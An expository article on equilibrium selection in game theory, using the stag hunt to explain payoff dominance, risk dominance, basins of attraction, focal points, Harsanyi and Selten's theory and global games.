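# Equilibrium selection: which equilibrium players reach when a game has several

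## Games with more than one equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several Nash equilibria. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of them players will reach, and why.

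The problem of selecting an equilibrium arises wherever people do well by matching one another, as when they choose a technical standard, decide how much effort to put into a team's joint work, or pick a side of the road to drive on. *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* (Mailath, 1998) explains why game theorists cannot ignore it. The standard model of a competitive market can also have several equilibria, but these almost always share the properties that interest economists, such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game often have little in common, and one may leave everybody much better off than another. Predicting only that players will reach an equilibrium may therefore not be very informative.

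### The stag hunt

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies they might choose. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) worked out the theory for players who act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

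The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who wait at their posts for a stag. If a hare runs past, a hunter who leaves to chase it gets a meal, but the others lose the stag. Miękisz (2018) assigns payoffs to a two-hunter version in his lecture notes, *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*. A stag is worth 10, which the two hunters share, and a hare is worth 3. Each hunter chooses without knowing the other's choice. Two stag hunters get 5 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does.

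| Payoff to a hunter who chooses | if the other hunts stag | if the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

Mailath uses the same table for a team of workers whose output depends on the lowest effort any of them makes. A worker who makes high effort gets 5 if everyone else does too and 0 if anyone makes low effort, while a worker who makes low effort gets 3 whatever the others do.

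A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do, or what the player believes they will do. The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag, which yields 5 rather than 3. The best response to a hare hunter is to hunt hare, which yields 3 rather than 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore equilibria, since neither hunter gains by switching alone. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either would gain by switching alone, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

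The two matching outcomes are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. A game with several strict equilibria, in which players do well by matching one another, is a coordination game. A stag hunt is a coordination game in which one equilibrium gives higher payoffs and another is safer.

Nash allowed players to use mixed strategies, which pick among the available choices with fixed probabilities, and this gives the game a third equilibrium. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 5 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, or 5*p* on average, while hunting hare always yields 3. The two are equal when 5*p* = 3, so *p* = 0.6. When both hunters choose stag with this probability, neither can gain by changing. The equilibrium is not strict, because either hunter could switch to pure stag or pure hare and do equally well. It is also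 a poor result, because the hunters choose differently 48 percent of the time and earn 3 each on average, which either could have had by hunting hare.

The 0.6 threshold matters more than the mixed equilibrium itself. Stag is a hunter's best response when the partner hunts stag with a probability above 0.6, and hare is the best response when the probability is below 0.6. A hunter who plans to hunt stag should therefore switch if the chance that the partner will hunt hare exceeds 40 percent, while a hunter who plans to hunt hare should switch only if the chance that the partner will hunt stag exceeds 60 percent.

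### What the definition leaves open

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, but his theorem does not limit how many a game can have. The definition of equilibrium identifies outcomes that would last if players reached them. In the stag hunt, both players hunting stag would last, and so would both hunting hare. The definition does not describe how players reach an outcome, so it cannot be used to determine which of these two they will reach.

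Nash was aware of the difficulty. He called a game solvable only if combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with another player's strategy from a different equilibrium always produces an equilibrium. The stag hunt fails this test because if one player hunts stag, as in one equilibrium, and the other hunts hare, as in the other, the stag hunter gets nothing.

Mailath describes how such a mismatch can arise between sensible people. One worker makes a high effort because he believes everyone else will, while a colleague makes a low effort because she believes everyone else will. Each choice is a best response to the worker's belief and belongs to some equilibrium, but both beliefs are false. Nash equilibrium rules this out by requiring beliefs to be correct, and Mailath objects that in many settings it is unclear where players would get correct beliefs.

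An older justification for Nash equilibrium has the same problem. According to the game theorist van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Nash argued that a rational prediction should be unique, that players should be able to work it out, and that knowing it should give them no reason to depart from it. Any prediction that meets these conditions must be a Nash equilibrium. But van Damme observes that the argument assumes a unique prediction, so a game with several equilibria still requires a reason for choosing one.

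Tightening the definition of equilibrium does not help choose between stag and hare. Theorists have proposed many refinements, which are extra conditions that an equilibrium must meet. Some, for instance, rule out equilibria that rest on threats no rational player would carry out. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that a strict equilibrium meets every established refinement. Stag and hare are both strict, so these refinements rule out neither.

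### When neither equilibrium is better, and when one is

Driving is a simple coordination game. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they do not. Keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria with the same payoffs, and the threshold is 0.5. Which side a country uses therefore depends on its history, not on the payoffs. An equilibrium that people play and expect others to play, such as keeping left, is called a convention. Mailath makes the same point about traffic lights. Stopping at green and going at red would also be an equilibrium, but drivers avoid it because of what they have seen other drivers do.

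Other games give the players an obvious reason to prefer one equilibrium. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, each player gets 10 if they match on one option, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they fail to match. Both matches are Nash equilibria, and the definition doesn't rank them, but few people would call them equally good solutions. The better option also carries little risk, since it is the best response whenever the other player chooses it with a probability above 1/11.

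The stag hunt falls between these cases and is harder than either. Everyone does better in all-stag, where everyone hunts stag, than in all-hare, where everyone hunts hare. But a hunter who goes after stag risks getting nothing, while hunting hare carries no risk. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) describes rational players as pulled one way by mutual benefit and the other way by personal risk. The risk arises because each hunter knows the payoffs and the rules but not what the other will do. Game theorists call this strategic uncertainty.

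### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two considerations in a theory that tries to select an equilibrium by reasoning alone. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In the stag hunt, all-stag payoff-dominates all-hare because each player gets 5 instead of 3.

Risk dominance compares how much each player would lose if they alone left each equilibrium. In a game with two players and two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. A hunter who switches alone loses 5 − 3 = 2 if both were hunting stag and 3 − 0 = 3 if both were hunting hare. The products are 2 × 2 = 4 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare is risk dominant.

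In a symmetric game, one that looks the same to both players, a shorter test for risk dominance is to find the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. Against such an opponent, stag pays 2.5 on average and hare pays 3. Skyrms describes a cautious hunter who has no idea what the partner will do and therefore hunts hare. This test agrees with the comparison of deviation losses because those losses also determine the threshold for stag. The threshold equals the loss at hare divided by the sum of the two losses, here 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6, and hare is risk dominant whenever it is above one half.

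"Risk" here refers to uncertainty about what the other person will do, not to a dislike of gambling. The payoffs already measure how much the hunters want each outcome, so a hunter who simply maximises the average payoff will follow the calculation. Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the danger with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person, with whom you cannot communicate, accepts a similar bet, and you lose $90,000 if that person declines. Both accepting is an equilibrium and pays more than both declining, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 percent sure that the other person will accept. They believe that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk it over.

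Risk dominance also depends on the exact payoffs, while payoff dominance depends only on their order. If a successful stag hunt is worth 4, as in Skyrms's version, instead of 5, the threshold rises to 0.75. If it is worth 7, the threshold falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, which makes stag risk dominant as well as payoff dominant. The two criteria conflict when a successful stag hunt is worth more than the hare but less than twice as much, which here means between 3 and 6.

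When players' interests differ, the product of losses can select an equilibrium where the 50-50 test cannot. One of Nash's examples from 1951 has two strict equilibria, one paying the players 1 and 2 and the other 2 and 1, so neither payoff-dominates. The players would lose 5 and 6 by deviating from the first, and 3 and 2 by deviating from the second. The products are 30 and 6, so the first is risk-dominant. Nash listed the game as unsolvable, then added that empirical tests showed a tendency toward this equilibrium. His one-line remark gives no details of the tests, so it is weak evidence, but it predates the concept of risk dominance by decades.

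### Basins of attraction

Much of the theory replaces two players who meet once with a large population whose members meet in random pairs and change their behaviour over time. In the stag hunt, let *x* be the share of the population that hunts stag. A stag hunter meets another stag hunter with probability *x* and earns 5*x* on average, while a hare hunter earns 3. If members tend to switch to the choice that currently earns more, *x* rises whenever it is above 0.6 and falls whenever it is below. A population that starts at 0.65 therefore ends with everyone hunting stag, while one that starts at 0.55 ends with everyone hunting hare, although most of its members began as stag hunters.

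The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a learning process leads to it. All-stag's basin is the top 0.4 of the range, and all-hare's is the bottom 0.6. Miękisz derives this split for the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Miękisz also notes that the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin in games of this type.

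Stag pays more than hare when 5*x* is greater than 3, which means that the share of hare hunters, 1 − *x*, is below 0.4. This threshold is both the largest chance of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still worth playing and the width of stag's basin, the range of starting points from which a population can arrive at stag.

The sizes of the basins equal the odds of reaching each equilibrium only if every starting share is equally likely, in which case populations would end up hunting hare 60 percent of the time. Hunters who grew up together, or who have just talked, may well start with a stag-hunting share of 0.9.

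### Kinds of evidence

Arguments from rationality derive players' choices from assumptions about what they know and believe. They can establish what players who meet those assumptions would do, but not whether real people meet them. They also have trouble explaining how players move from one equilibrium to another. Skyrms objects that rational-choice theory has no account of how hunters who all expect each other to hunt hare would come to expect stag.

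In theorems about learning and evolution, the theorist fixes a rule by which people revise their choices and proves where the population goes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), researchers at first hoped that this would solve the selection problem, but then found that they had to choose among several competing notions of evolutionary stability. The result can also depend on details of the learners, such as their attitude to risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves for large populations that sufficiently risk-seeking learners settle in the long run on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-averse ones on the equilibrium with the better worst case.

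In laboratory experiments, researchers control the payoffs and can change one of them to see how people respond. The results are mixed. Skyrms cites evidence that people will hunt stag even when it is risky, while van Damme and Carlsson cite experiments in which subjects frequently miss the better equilibrium. The sessions are also short and the stakes small.

Historical cases cover longer periods and involve higher stakes than laboratory experiments, but researchers have to reconstruct the payoffs, and each case happened only once. Researchers can also simulate players with computer programs that adjust their choices as they play, and run the same game from hundreds of starting points. The results apply to people only to the extent that people learn in a similar way.

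## What reasoning about the game can settle

Suppose two hunters are perfectly rational and this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. They know the payoffs but have no history together. If reasoning alone can select an equilibrium, these two should be able to find it.

### The circle

A hunter should go for stag if the chance that her partner will do so is above 0.6, and the same is true for him. To judge that chance, she has to predict his decision, which depends on what he expects her to do, and so on what he thinks she expects of him. However far she continues this reasoning, she won't reach a fact about the game that settles what to do. The reasoning supports stag if each expects stag and expects the other to expect it, and it supports hare equally well if they expect hare.

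The regress arises even in the game that pays 10 for matching on one option and 1 for matching on the other. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, describes a version in which two people in separate rooms each press a red or a white key, and matching on white wins them ten times as much as matching on red. He argues that common knowledge of rationality does not imply pressing white, even though it seems the obvious choice, because white is the right key only for someone who expects the other person to press it.

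The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce worked out in 1984 what common knowledge of rationality implies. A rational player takes only actions that are best responses to some belief about what the other player will do. The other player, knowing this, can rule out the first player's other actions, and some of their own actions may then no longer be best responses to any belief they could still hold. The same reasoning repeats until no more actions can be ruled out. Theorists call the remaining actions rationalizable. In the stag hunt, both actions are rationalizable, since stag is the best response to stag and hare to hare. Two rational hunters may therefore end up at either equilibrium, or at neither.

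Sugden also asks where a rational hunter's beliefs could come from. Two weather forecasters may disagree about the chance of rain in ten days, but each can point to climate records and a theory of the atmosphere. A hunter who knows only that her partner is rational has no such evidence, but the standard theory still requires her to assign a probability to what he will do. Sugden concludes that in some games the assumption of common knowledge of rationality is incoherent. His argument applies only to what players can deduce from the game itself, since hunters who have seen each other hunt before do have evidence.

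### Why refinements do not help

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, introduced in 1975, refines Nash equilibrium by assuming that players occasionally take an action they did not intend. An equilibrium qualifies if each player's choice remains a best response to some pattern of mistakes by the others, however rare the mistakes become.

The test can rule out an equilibrium when a player is indifferent between strategies. Suppose a lone stag hunter gets 3 instead of 0 in the stag hunt. Both hunting hare is still an equilibrium, because a player who switches to stag alone still gets 3. But if the partner hunts stag by mistake with a small probability *e*, the expected payoff is 3 + 2*e* from stag and 3 from hare. Hunting stag is then better, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare fails the test.

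In the original game, both equilibria pass, because a rare mistake by the partner cannot move the chance of stag across the 0.6 threshold. Any strict equilibrium passes for the same reason. Deviating lowers a player's payoff by a definite amount, and sufficiently rare mistakes change average payoffs by less than that.

### Focal points and conventions

People often solve coordination problems that rational deduction leaves open. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, they said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that stands out even though the players have not agreed on it.

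Sugden's version with keys marked "heads" and "tails" isolates the effect. Both keys pay the same if the players match, so only the labels differ. Schelling conjectured that most people would choose heads, because heads conventionally comes first and each player can expect the other to recognise this. Sugden cites an experiment that confirmed the prediction. People also look for focal points deliberately. When Mehta, Starmer and Sugden asked participants to name a year, many gave the year they were born. When they paid participants for matching a partner, most named 1990, the year of the experiment.

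Focal points depend on information that the payoffs leave out, such as labels and shared habits. The reasoning is still circular, because the prominence of heads gives a player a reason to press it only if they expect the other player to act on that prominence. In the stag hunt, it is also less clear which choice should stand out. Van Damme and Carlsson note that many game theorists would consider the better equilibrium the natural focal point, but a hunter might equally notice that hare is the only choice with a guaranteed payoff.

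The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises his account as treating conventions as arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups. Each corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, and Lewis's full definition also requires that people widely follow the convention and that there is common knowledge about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts share the idea that conventions are "up to us", because neither human nature nor the world determines them.

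Lewis also considered games that a population plays repeatedly. According to *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, this began a line of analysis that became central to evolutionary game theory. Repetition gives players the evidence that Sugden's rational players lack. If everyone drove on the left yesterday, left stands out today, and drivers have a reason to expect others to do the same. Lewis can explain why a convention lasts once a group has adopted it.

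### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposes criteria for picking one equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game, meaning one in which players cannot make binding agreements. Van Damme derives the theory from three requirements. As in Nash's argument, the recommendation must be unique and nobody can have a reason to depart from it. The theory must also apply regardless of the context in which the game arises. The solution can therefore depend only on the mathematical structure of the game, and Harsanyi and Selten deliberately excluded history and labels.

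In the driving game, the payoffs are the same whether both drivers keep left or both keep right, so the theory cannot select either side. The only equilibrium that treats the two sides alike has each driver choose a side at random, so they choose different sides half the time. Van Damme points out that a theory that let context decide such cases would have to accept several solutions to the same game.

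To find the solution, Harsanyi and Selten first add a small probability of mistakes to every action and break the game into parts that they can solve separately. They then delete inferior actions. An action is inferior if another action is a best response to every belief that the first is, and to other beliefs as well. Finally, they compare the remaining equilibria, preferring one that payoff-dominates another and using risk dominance only when payoff dominance does not decide between the two.

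Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects one outcome where Nash equilibrium allows many. Suppose two people bargain over a dollar and one of them can get α dollars by walking away. The theory gives that person a share of one half or the square root of α, whichever is larger. An outside option of 16 cents therefore leaves the person's share at 50 cents, while one of 36 cents raises it to 60 cents.

Some of the theory's answers are hard to interpret. Güth and Selten applied it to the sale of an artwork that might be a forgery and found that the price jumped at certain parameter values. Van Damme reports that they could not find a plausible intuitive reason for the jumps. The solution can also depend on how a theorist writes down the game. The theory assumes that every action has the same chance of occurring by mistake, so listing an action twice makes that mistake twice as likely, which can change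 the solution.

### Deriving risk dominance from axioms

Harsanyi and Selten did not simply assume that risk dominance should depend on the product of deviation losses. They derived it from four axioms for games with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria:

1. Completeness: either one equilibrium dominates the other or the two tie.
2. Symmetry: if the players are in mirror-image positions and prefer different equilibria, the equilibria tie.
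3. Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best responses to every belief, the ranking is the same in both.
4. Monotonicity: if an equilibrium dominates or ties, and one player's payoff there rises while all other payoffs stay the same, that equilibrium dominates.

A variant of the stag hunt shows how these axioms select hare. The payoff from hunting stag together rises from 5 to 6, so a hunter who deviates alone from either equilibrium loses 3. The second hunter's payoff then falls by 3 whenever the first hunts stag and rises by 3 whenever the first hunts hare. These two adjustments don't depend on the second hunter's choice, so all best responses stay the same. The table lists the first hunter's payoff first.

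| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 6, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First hunts hare | 3, 3 | 3, 6 |

The second hunter is now in the first hunter's position with stag and hare exchanged. The first prefers all-stag and the second prefers all-hare, so by symmetry the two equilibria tie. By best-reply invariance, they also tie in the game before we changed the second hunter's payoffs, where a joint stag hunt pays each hunter 6. The running example is the same game with the 6 lowered to 5. If all-stag dominated or tied there, monotonicity would make it dominant when the payoff rose to 6. Since the equilibria tie at 6, all-hare must dominate in the running example.

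In general, an equilibrium risk-dominates if the two players' thresholds for playing it add up to less than 1. In the stag hunt, the thresholds for stag add up to 1.2 and those for hare to 0.8. This rule is equivalent to comparing the products of losses. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be what the players lose by deviating alone from all-stag, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ what they lose by deviating alone from all-hare. The thresholds for stag are *h*₁/(*s*₁ + *h*₁) and *h*₂/(*s*₂ + *h*₂), and their sum is below 1 exactly when *h*₁*h*₂ is smaller than *s*₁*s*₂.

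Best-reply invariance is the axiom that a supporter of payoff dominance should reject. Suppose each hunter in the running example gets a bonus of 3 whenever the other hunts hare. No best response changes, but all-hare now pays 6 and all-stag still pays 5, so all-hare becomes payoff dominant. A rule that satisfies the axiom must select the same equilibrium with and without the bonus, so it cannot follow payoff dominance in both games. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory uses payoff dominance, so it violates the axiom on which they based risk dominance.

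### The case for payoff dominance

In the stag hunt, Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects all-stag even though all-hare is risk dominant. Van Damme explains that they assumed rational players could rely on collective rationality, since both hunters prefer all-stag, both know this, and neither has a reason to deviate once they expect it. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a related argument from Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. The hunters know that they would talk each other into stag if they could communicate, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this argument comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one, when the problem was to explain the choices of separate individuals.

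An example from van Damme shows that it can also be unclear which group's interest should count. In a three-player game, everyone gets 1 if the third player opts out at the start. If the third player stays in, the first two play a coordination game. One match gives all three players 2, and the other gives the first two 3 each and the third nothing. Every equilibrium of the whole game gives everybody either 1 or 2, so payoff dominance selects the one in which the third player stays in. But once the third player has stayed in, payoff dominance applied to the first two alone selects the match that gives them 3. A third player who foresees this will opt out.

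Other theorists expected players to reach the efficient equilibrium long before Harsanyi and Selten did. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) cite Luce and Raiffa as well as Schelling for this view, but find that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance alone predicts laboratory behaviour.

### Aumann's objection

Players who cannot be sure of reaching the better equilibrium without talking might agree on it first. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that even this could fail. Sugden adapts his argument to two drivers who agree to keep left. A rational driver's only reason to keep left is that the other probably will, and the agreement gives the other no independent reason either, so the same regress arises again. If one driver irrationally believes that promises bind, and the other knows it, they coordinate easily.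 The drivers at least have no motive to mislead each other, since each wants the other to know which side to expect.

Robert Aumann showed in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that some stag hunts lack this safeguard. In his game, a player who chooses the safe action does better if the other player takes the risk:

| Payoff to a player who chooses | if the other chooses stag | if the other chooses hare |
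|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hare | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the players promise each other to choose stag. A player who intends to keep the promise wants the other to choose stag, because that raises their payoff from 0 to 9. A player who intends to choose hare also wants this, because it raises their payoff from 7 to 8. Both kinds of player would make the promise, so it is not evidence that a player will choose stag.

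The promise would have to make each player very confident in the other, because stag is the best response only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 7/8. A player who believes there is a 50 percent chance that the other will choose stag expects a payoff of 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. An uninformative promise leaves that belief unchanged, so the player still chooses hare. An agreement to play an equilibrium is therefore not enough to make the players carry it out, even though neither would gain by breaking it if the other were certain to keep it.

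The objection does not apply to the running example, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does and so gains nothing from falsely promising to hunt stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested this distinction by letting subjects announce their intentions before choosing. Pairs reached the better equilibrium 70 percent of the time when the safe action paid a fixed amount, but only 18.5 percent of the time when it paid more if the other player took the risk. Without communication, the latter rate was 5.5 percent, so the objection identifies a real weakness in such agreements, but its strict conclusion is too strong.

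In 1988 the economist Joseph Farrell had found the argument compelling if players choose their action before their message, but thought matters unclear if they speak first. In that case, a speaker who expects the listener to believe a promise to choose stag does best to keep it, since keeping it yields 9 and breaking it yields 8, but whether the listener will believe it is an open question. Farrell and Matthew Rabin later acknowledged the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would do much to get both players to choose stag.

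Harsanyi and Selten accepted that communication might not lead players to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". Their theory therefore assumes payoff dominance, which leaves a sceptic without an argument for it.

### When pairwise comparisons run in a circle

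For games with more actions or players, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance by how players form beliefs. Suppose the players know that one of two equilibria is the solution, but not which. Each player assigns some probability to the first and chooses a best response. The others do not know this probability, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the stag hunt, a hunter who assigns all-stag a probability above 0.6 will hunt stag, so the others expect that hunter to hunt stag with probability 0.4.

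The players then gradually replace these initial beliefs with beliefs based on one another's actual plans, until plans and beliefs agree. Harsanyi and Selten called this the tracing procedure. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.4, hunting stag gives an average payoff of 2 and hunting hare gives 3, so both hunters start by planning to hunt hare. Learning the other's plan gives each hunter more reason to hunt hare, so the process ends with both hunting hare, the same equilibrium that the simpler definition selects.

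With three actions, comparing equilibria in pairs may not produce a ranking. In the following game, each entry is the payoff to the player who chooses the action on the left:

| | if the other chooses A | if the other chooses B | if the other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Matching on any action is a strict equilibrium that pays 3. A player who alone switches from A to B loses 3, while one who alone switches from B to A loses only 1, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates A. The third action does not affect any of these comparisons because it is never a best response to a mixture of the two being compared.

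Payoff dominance cannot resolve the cycle in risk dominance, because all three matches give the same payoffs. A theory based only on the payoffs must treat the three actions alike, and in the only equilibrium that does so, each player chooses each action with probability one third. The players then earn 5/3 on average, little more than half what any match would give them. Van Damme notes that Harsanyi and Selten's own book contains an example in which risk dominance is cyclic.

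Risk dominance can be circular, as when A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, only if some mismatches give a nonzero payoff. If every mismatch gives both players zero, a player who deviates loses the whole equilibrium payoff, and risk dominance ranks equilibria by the product of the players' payoffs. Other ways of comparing equilibria can be circular even in these games. In *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology*, Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers (1997) defined one equilibrium as dominating another if the first displaces the second in a wave moving through a population, and they constructed such games in which this relation is circular.

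In 1989, Güth and Kalkofen replaced risk dominance with a measure that also takes account of how strongly one equilibrium dominates another. This avoids circular comparisons, but theorists can combine the players' individual measures in different ways, and the choice can change the solution. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi abandoned pairwise comparisons. He measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge, and selected the most likely one. Van Damme describes this as a search for the least risky equilibrium among all of them at once. Harsanyi also stopped using payoff comparisons, which he and Selten had ranked first in 1988. Without them, only risk counts in the stag hunt, and it favors hare.

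Adding players causes a different disagreement. Suppose that a stag pays each hunter 5 if everyone in the group hunts it and nothing otherwise, and that a hare is worth 1.5. With two hunters, the main theories based on risk all select stag. In larger groups they diverge:

| Selection rule | Condition for selecting stag with *n* hunters | Largest group that hunts stag |
|---|---|---|
| Güth's comparison of deviation losses | 0.3 < 0.5 | No limit |
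| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.3 < 0.7 to the power *n* − 1 | 4 |
| Payoffs known with a small error | 0.3 < 1/*n* | 3 |

The hare is worth 0.3 times as much as the stag. In Harsanyi and Selten's calculation, each hunter chooses stag if the probability that all the others will is above 0.3, so the others expect that hunter to choose stag with probability 0.7. The probability that all *n* − 1 others choose stag is then 0.7 to the power *n* − 1, and stag is worth hunting only if that exceeds 0.3. Van Damme and Carlsson find it counterintuitive that Güth's answer does not depend on the size of the group, since one defector can ruin the hunt.

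Norde and colleagues proved in 1996, as van Damme reports, that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets three requirements. It gives a solution for every game, it selects the highest-payoff option for a person deciding alone, and it is consistent, meaning that if some players commit to their part of a solution, the rest of it also solves the game left for the others. A theory that rules out some equilibria must therefore fail at least one of these requirements. This holds because any equilibrium of a game can be part of the unique equilibrium of some larger game. A theory that meets all three requirements must accept that unique equilibrium and, by consistency, the part of it that lies in the smaller game. In the stag hunt, such a theory would have to accept all-stag, all-hare and the mixed equilibrium.

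## Selection when payoffs are known with a small error

Rational hunters who know the payoffs exactly may choose either stag or hare. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied a model in which chance picks the game from a class of games and each player sees the game's payoffs with a small private error. They called this a global game. For two players with two actions each, they proved that as the error shrinks towards zero, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

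### A hare of uncertain value

Suppose the hunters do not know exactly what a hare is worth. Hunting stag still gives each hunter 5 if both do it and 0 otherwise, but hunting hare gives *t*. The value of *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range wider than 0 to 5, say from −1 to 6. A negative value means the hare is not worth the effort of catching.

Each hunter estimates *t* by looking around the forest, as van Damme and Carlsson imagine in their paper on stag hunts. The estimate, called a signal, equals *t* plus an error of at most 0.1 in either direction. The two errors are independent, and neither hunter sees the other's signal.

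If both hunters knew *t* exactly, hare would be dominant when *t* is above 5, meaning that it would be the best choice whatever the other hunter does. Stag would be dominant when *t* is below 0. When *t* is between 0 and 5, as in the running example (*t* = 3), all-stag and all-hare would both be equilibria.

### How certainty spreads from the extremes

A hunter whose signal is above 5 hunts hare, because the hare's expected value equals the signal and stag never pays more than 5.

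When a hunter's signal is exactly 5, the partner's signal is equally likely to be above or below 5, and a partner who sees more than 5 hunts hare. The average payoff from stag is therefore at most 2.5, even if the partner hunts stag at every lower signal, while the payoff from hare is 5. Because this gap is wide, hare is also better at signals slightly below 5. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, the calculation rules out stag at all signals above about 4.85.

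Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that a partner with a signal above 4.85 will hunt hare. Repeating the calculation from 4.85 instead of 5 rules out stag at all signals above about 4.72, and further rounds lower the boundary again. In every round, a hunter whose signal is at the boundary expects at most 2.5 from stag, so the boundary keeps falling until the hare is worth only 2.5.

The same reasoning also works upward from low signals. A hunter with a signal below 0 hunts stag. A hunter with a signal of exactly 0 has an even chance of facing a partner whose signal is below 0, so stag pays at least 2.5 on average and hare pays nothing. Repeating this step raises the boundary below which hunters choose stag until it also reaches 2.5. The only plan that survives is to hunt stag at signals below 2.5 and hare at signals above it.

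When *t* is 3, both signals lie between 2.9 and 3.1, so both hunters choose hare, although both know that hunting stag together would give a higher payoff. Hare is also the risk-dominant choice whenever *t* is above 2.5, half the payoff from a joint stag hunt.

### Why the odds at the boundary are even

The derivation depends on a hunter whose signal is at the boundary believing that the partner's signal is equally likely to fall on either side. The partner's signal is higher than the hunter's exactly when the partner's error is higher. Since all values of *t* were equally likely beforehand, the hunter cannot tell from a signal of 2.5 whether their own error is high or low. Both errors come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be the larger.

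This reasoning does not depend on the size of the errors, so the boundary is the same whether they are at most 0.001 or at most 0.1. Both equilibria return only when the errors are exactly zero.

The same reasoning applies when all *n* hunters must cooperate to catch the stag. A hunter at the boundary is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* signals, which means the chance that all the others have lower signals, and so hunt stag, is 1/*n*. The boundary is therefore 5/*n*, or about 1.67 for three hunters.

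### What the small error changes

With a small error, the hunters still have very good information about the hare's value, *t*, but they no longer have common knowledge of it. A hunter with a signal of 3 knows that *t* is at most 3.1. The partner's signal is then at most 3.2, so the hunter also knows that the partner knows that *t* is at most 3.3. Each further layer of knowledge raises this bound by 0.2, so the hunters have only ten layers of knowledge that the hare is worth less than 5.

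Not every kind of uncertainty about payoffs selects an equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson consider a version closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter has a small, independent probability *e* of finding an unusually valuable hare. Suppose an ordinary hare is worth 3, and a hunter always chases a hare worth more than 5. If the other hunter otherwise goes for stag, a hunter who has found only an ordinary hare can expect 5(1 − *e*) from stag, which is more than 3 when *e* is below 0.4. Both equilibria then survive, because a hunter can't infer the other's luck from his own. Selection in the global game depends on both hunters estimating the same unknown value.

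Few people could carry out dozens of rounds of elimination, and van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau described his hunters as much less rational, not even thinking about the next day. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, reply that a simple rule of thumb leads to the same choice. A player estimates the payoffs from the signal, assumes that every possible share of the others choosing a given action is equally likely, and picks the best response. With one partner, this means assuming a 50% chance that the partner chooses each action. The rule explains how ordinary people could act as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that they hold such beliefs.

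### Beyond two actions

Risk dominance compares two equilibria at a time, and these comparisons can form a cycle when players have three or more actions. In 1995, Morris, Rob and Shin introduced a related idea that avoids pairwise comparison. An action is *p*-dominant if it is the best response whenever the opponent plays it with probability at least *p*, whatever the opponent does the rest of the time. The property is stronger when *p* is lower. In the running example, hare is 0.4-dominant and stag is 0.6-dominant.

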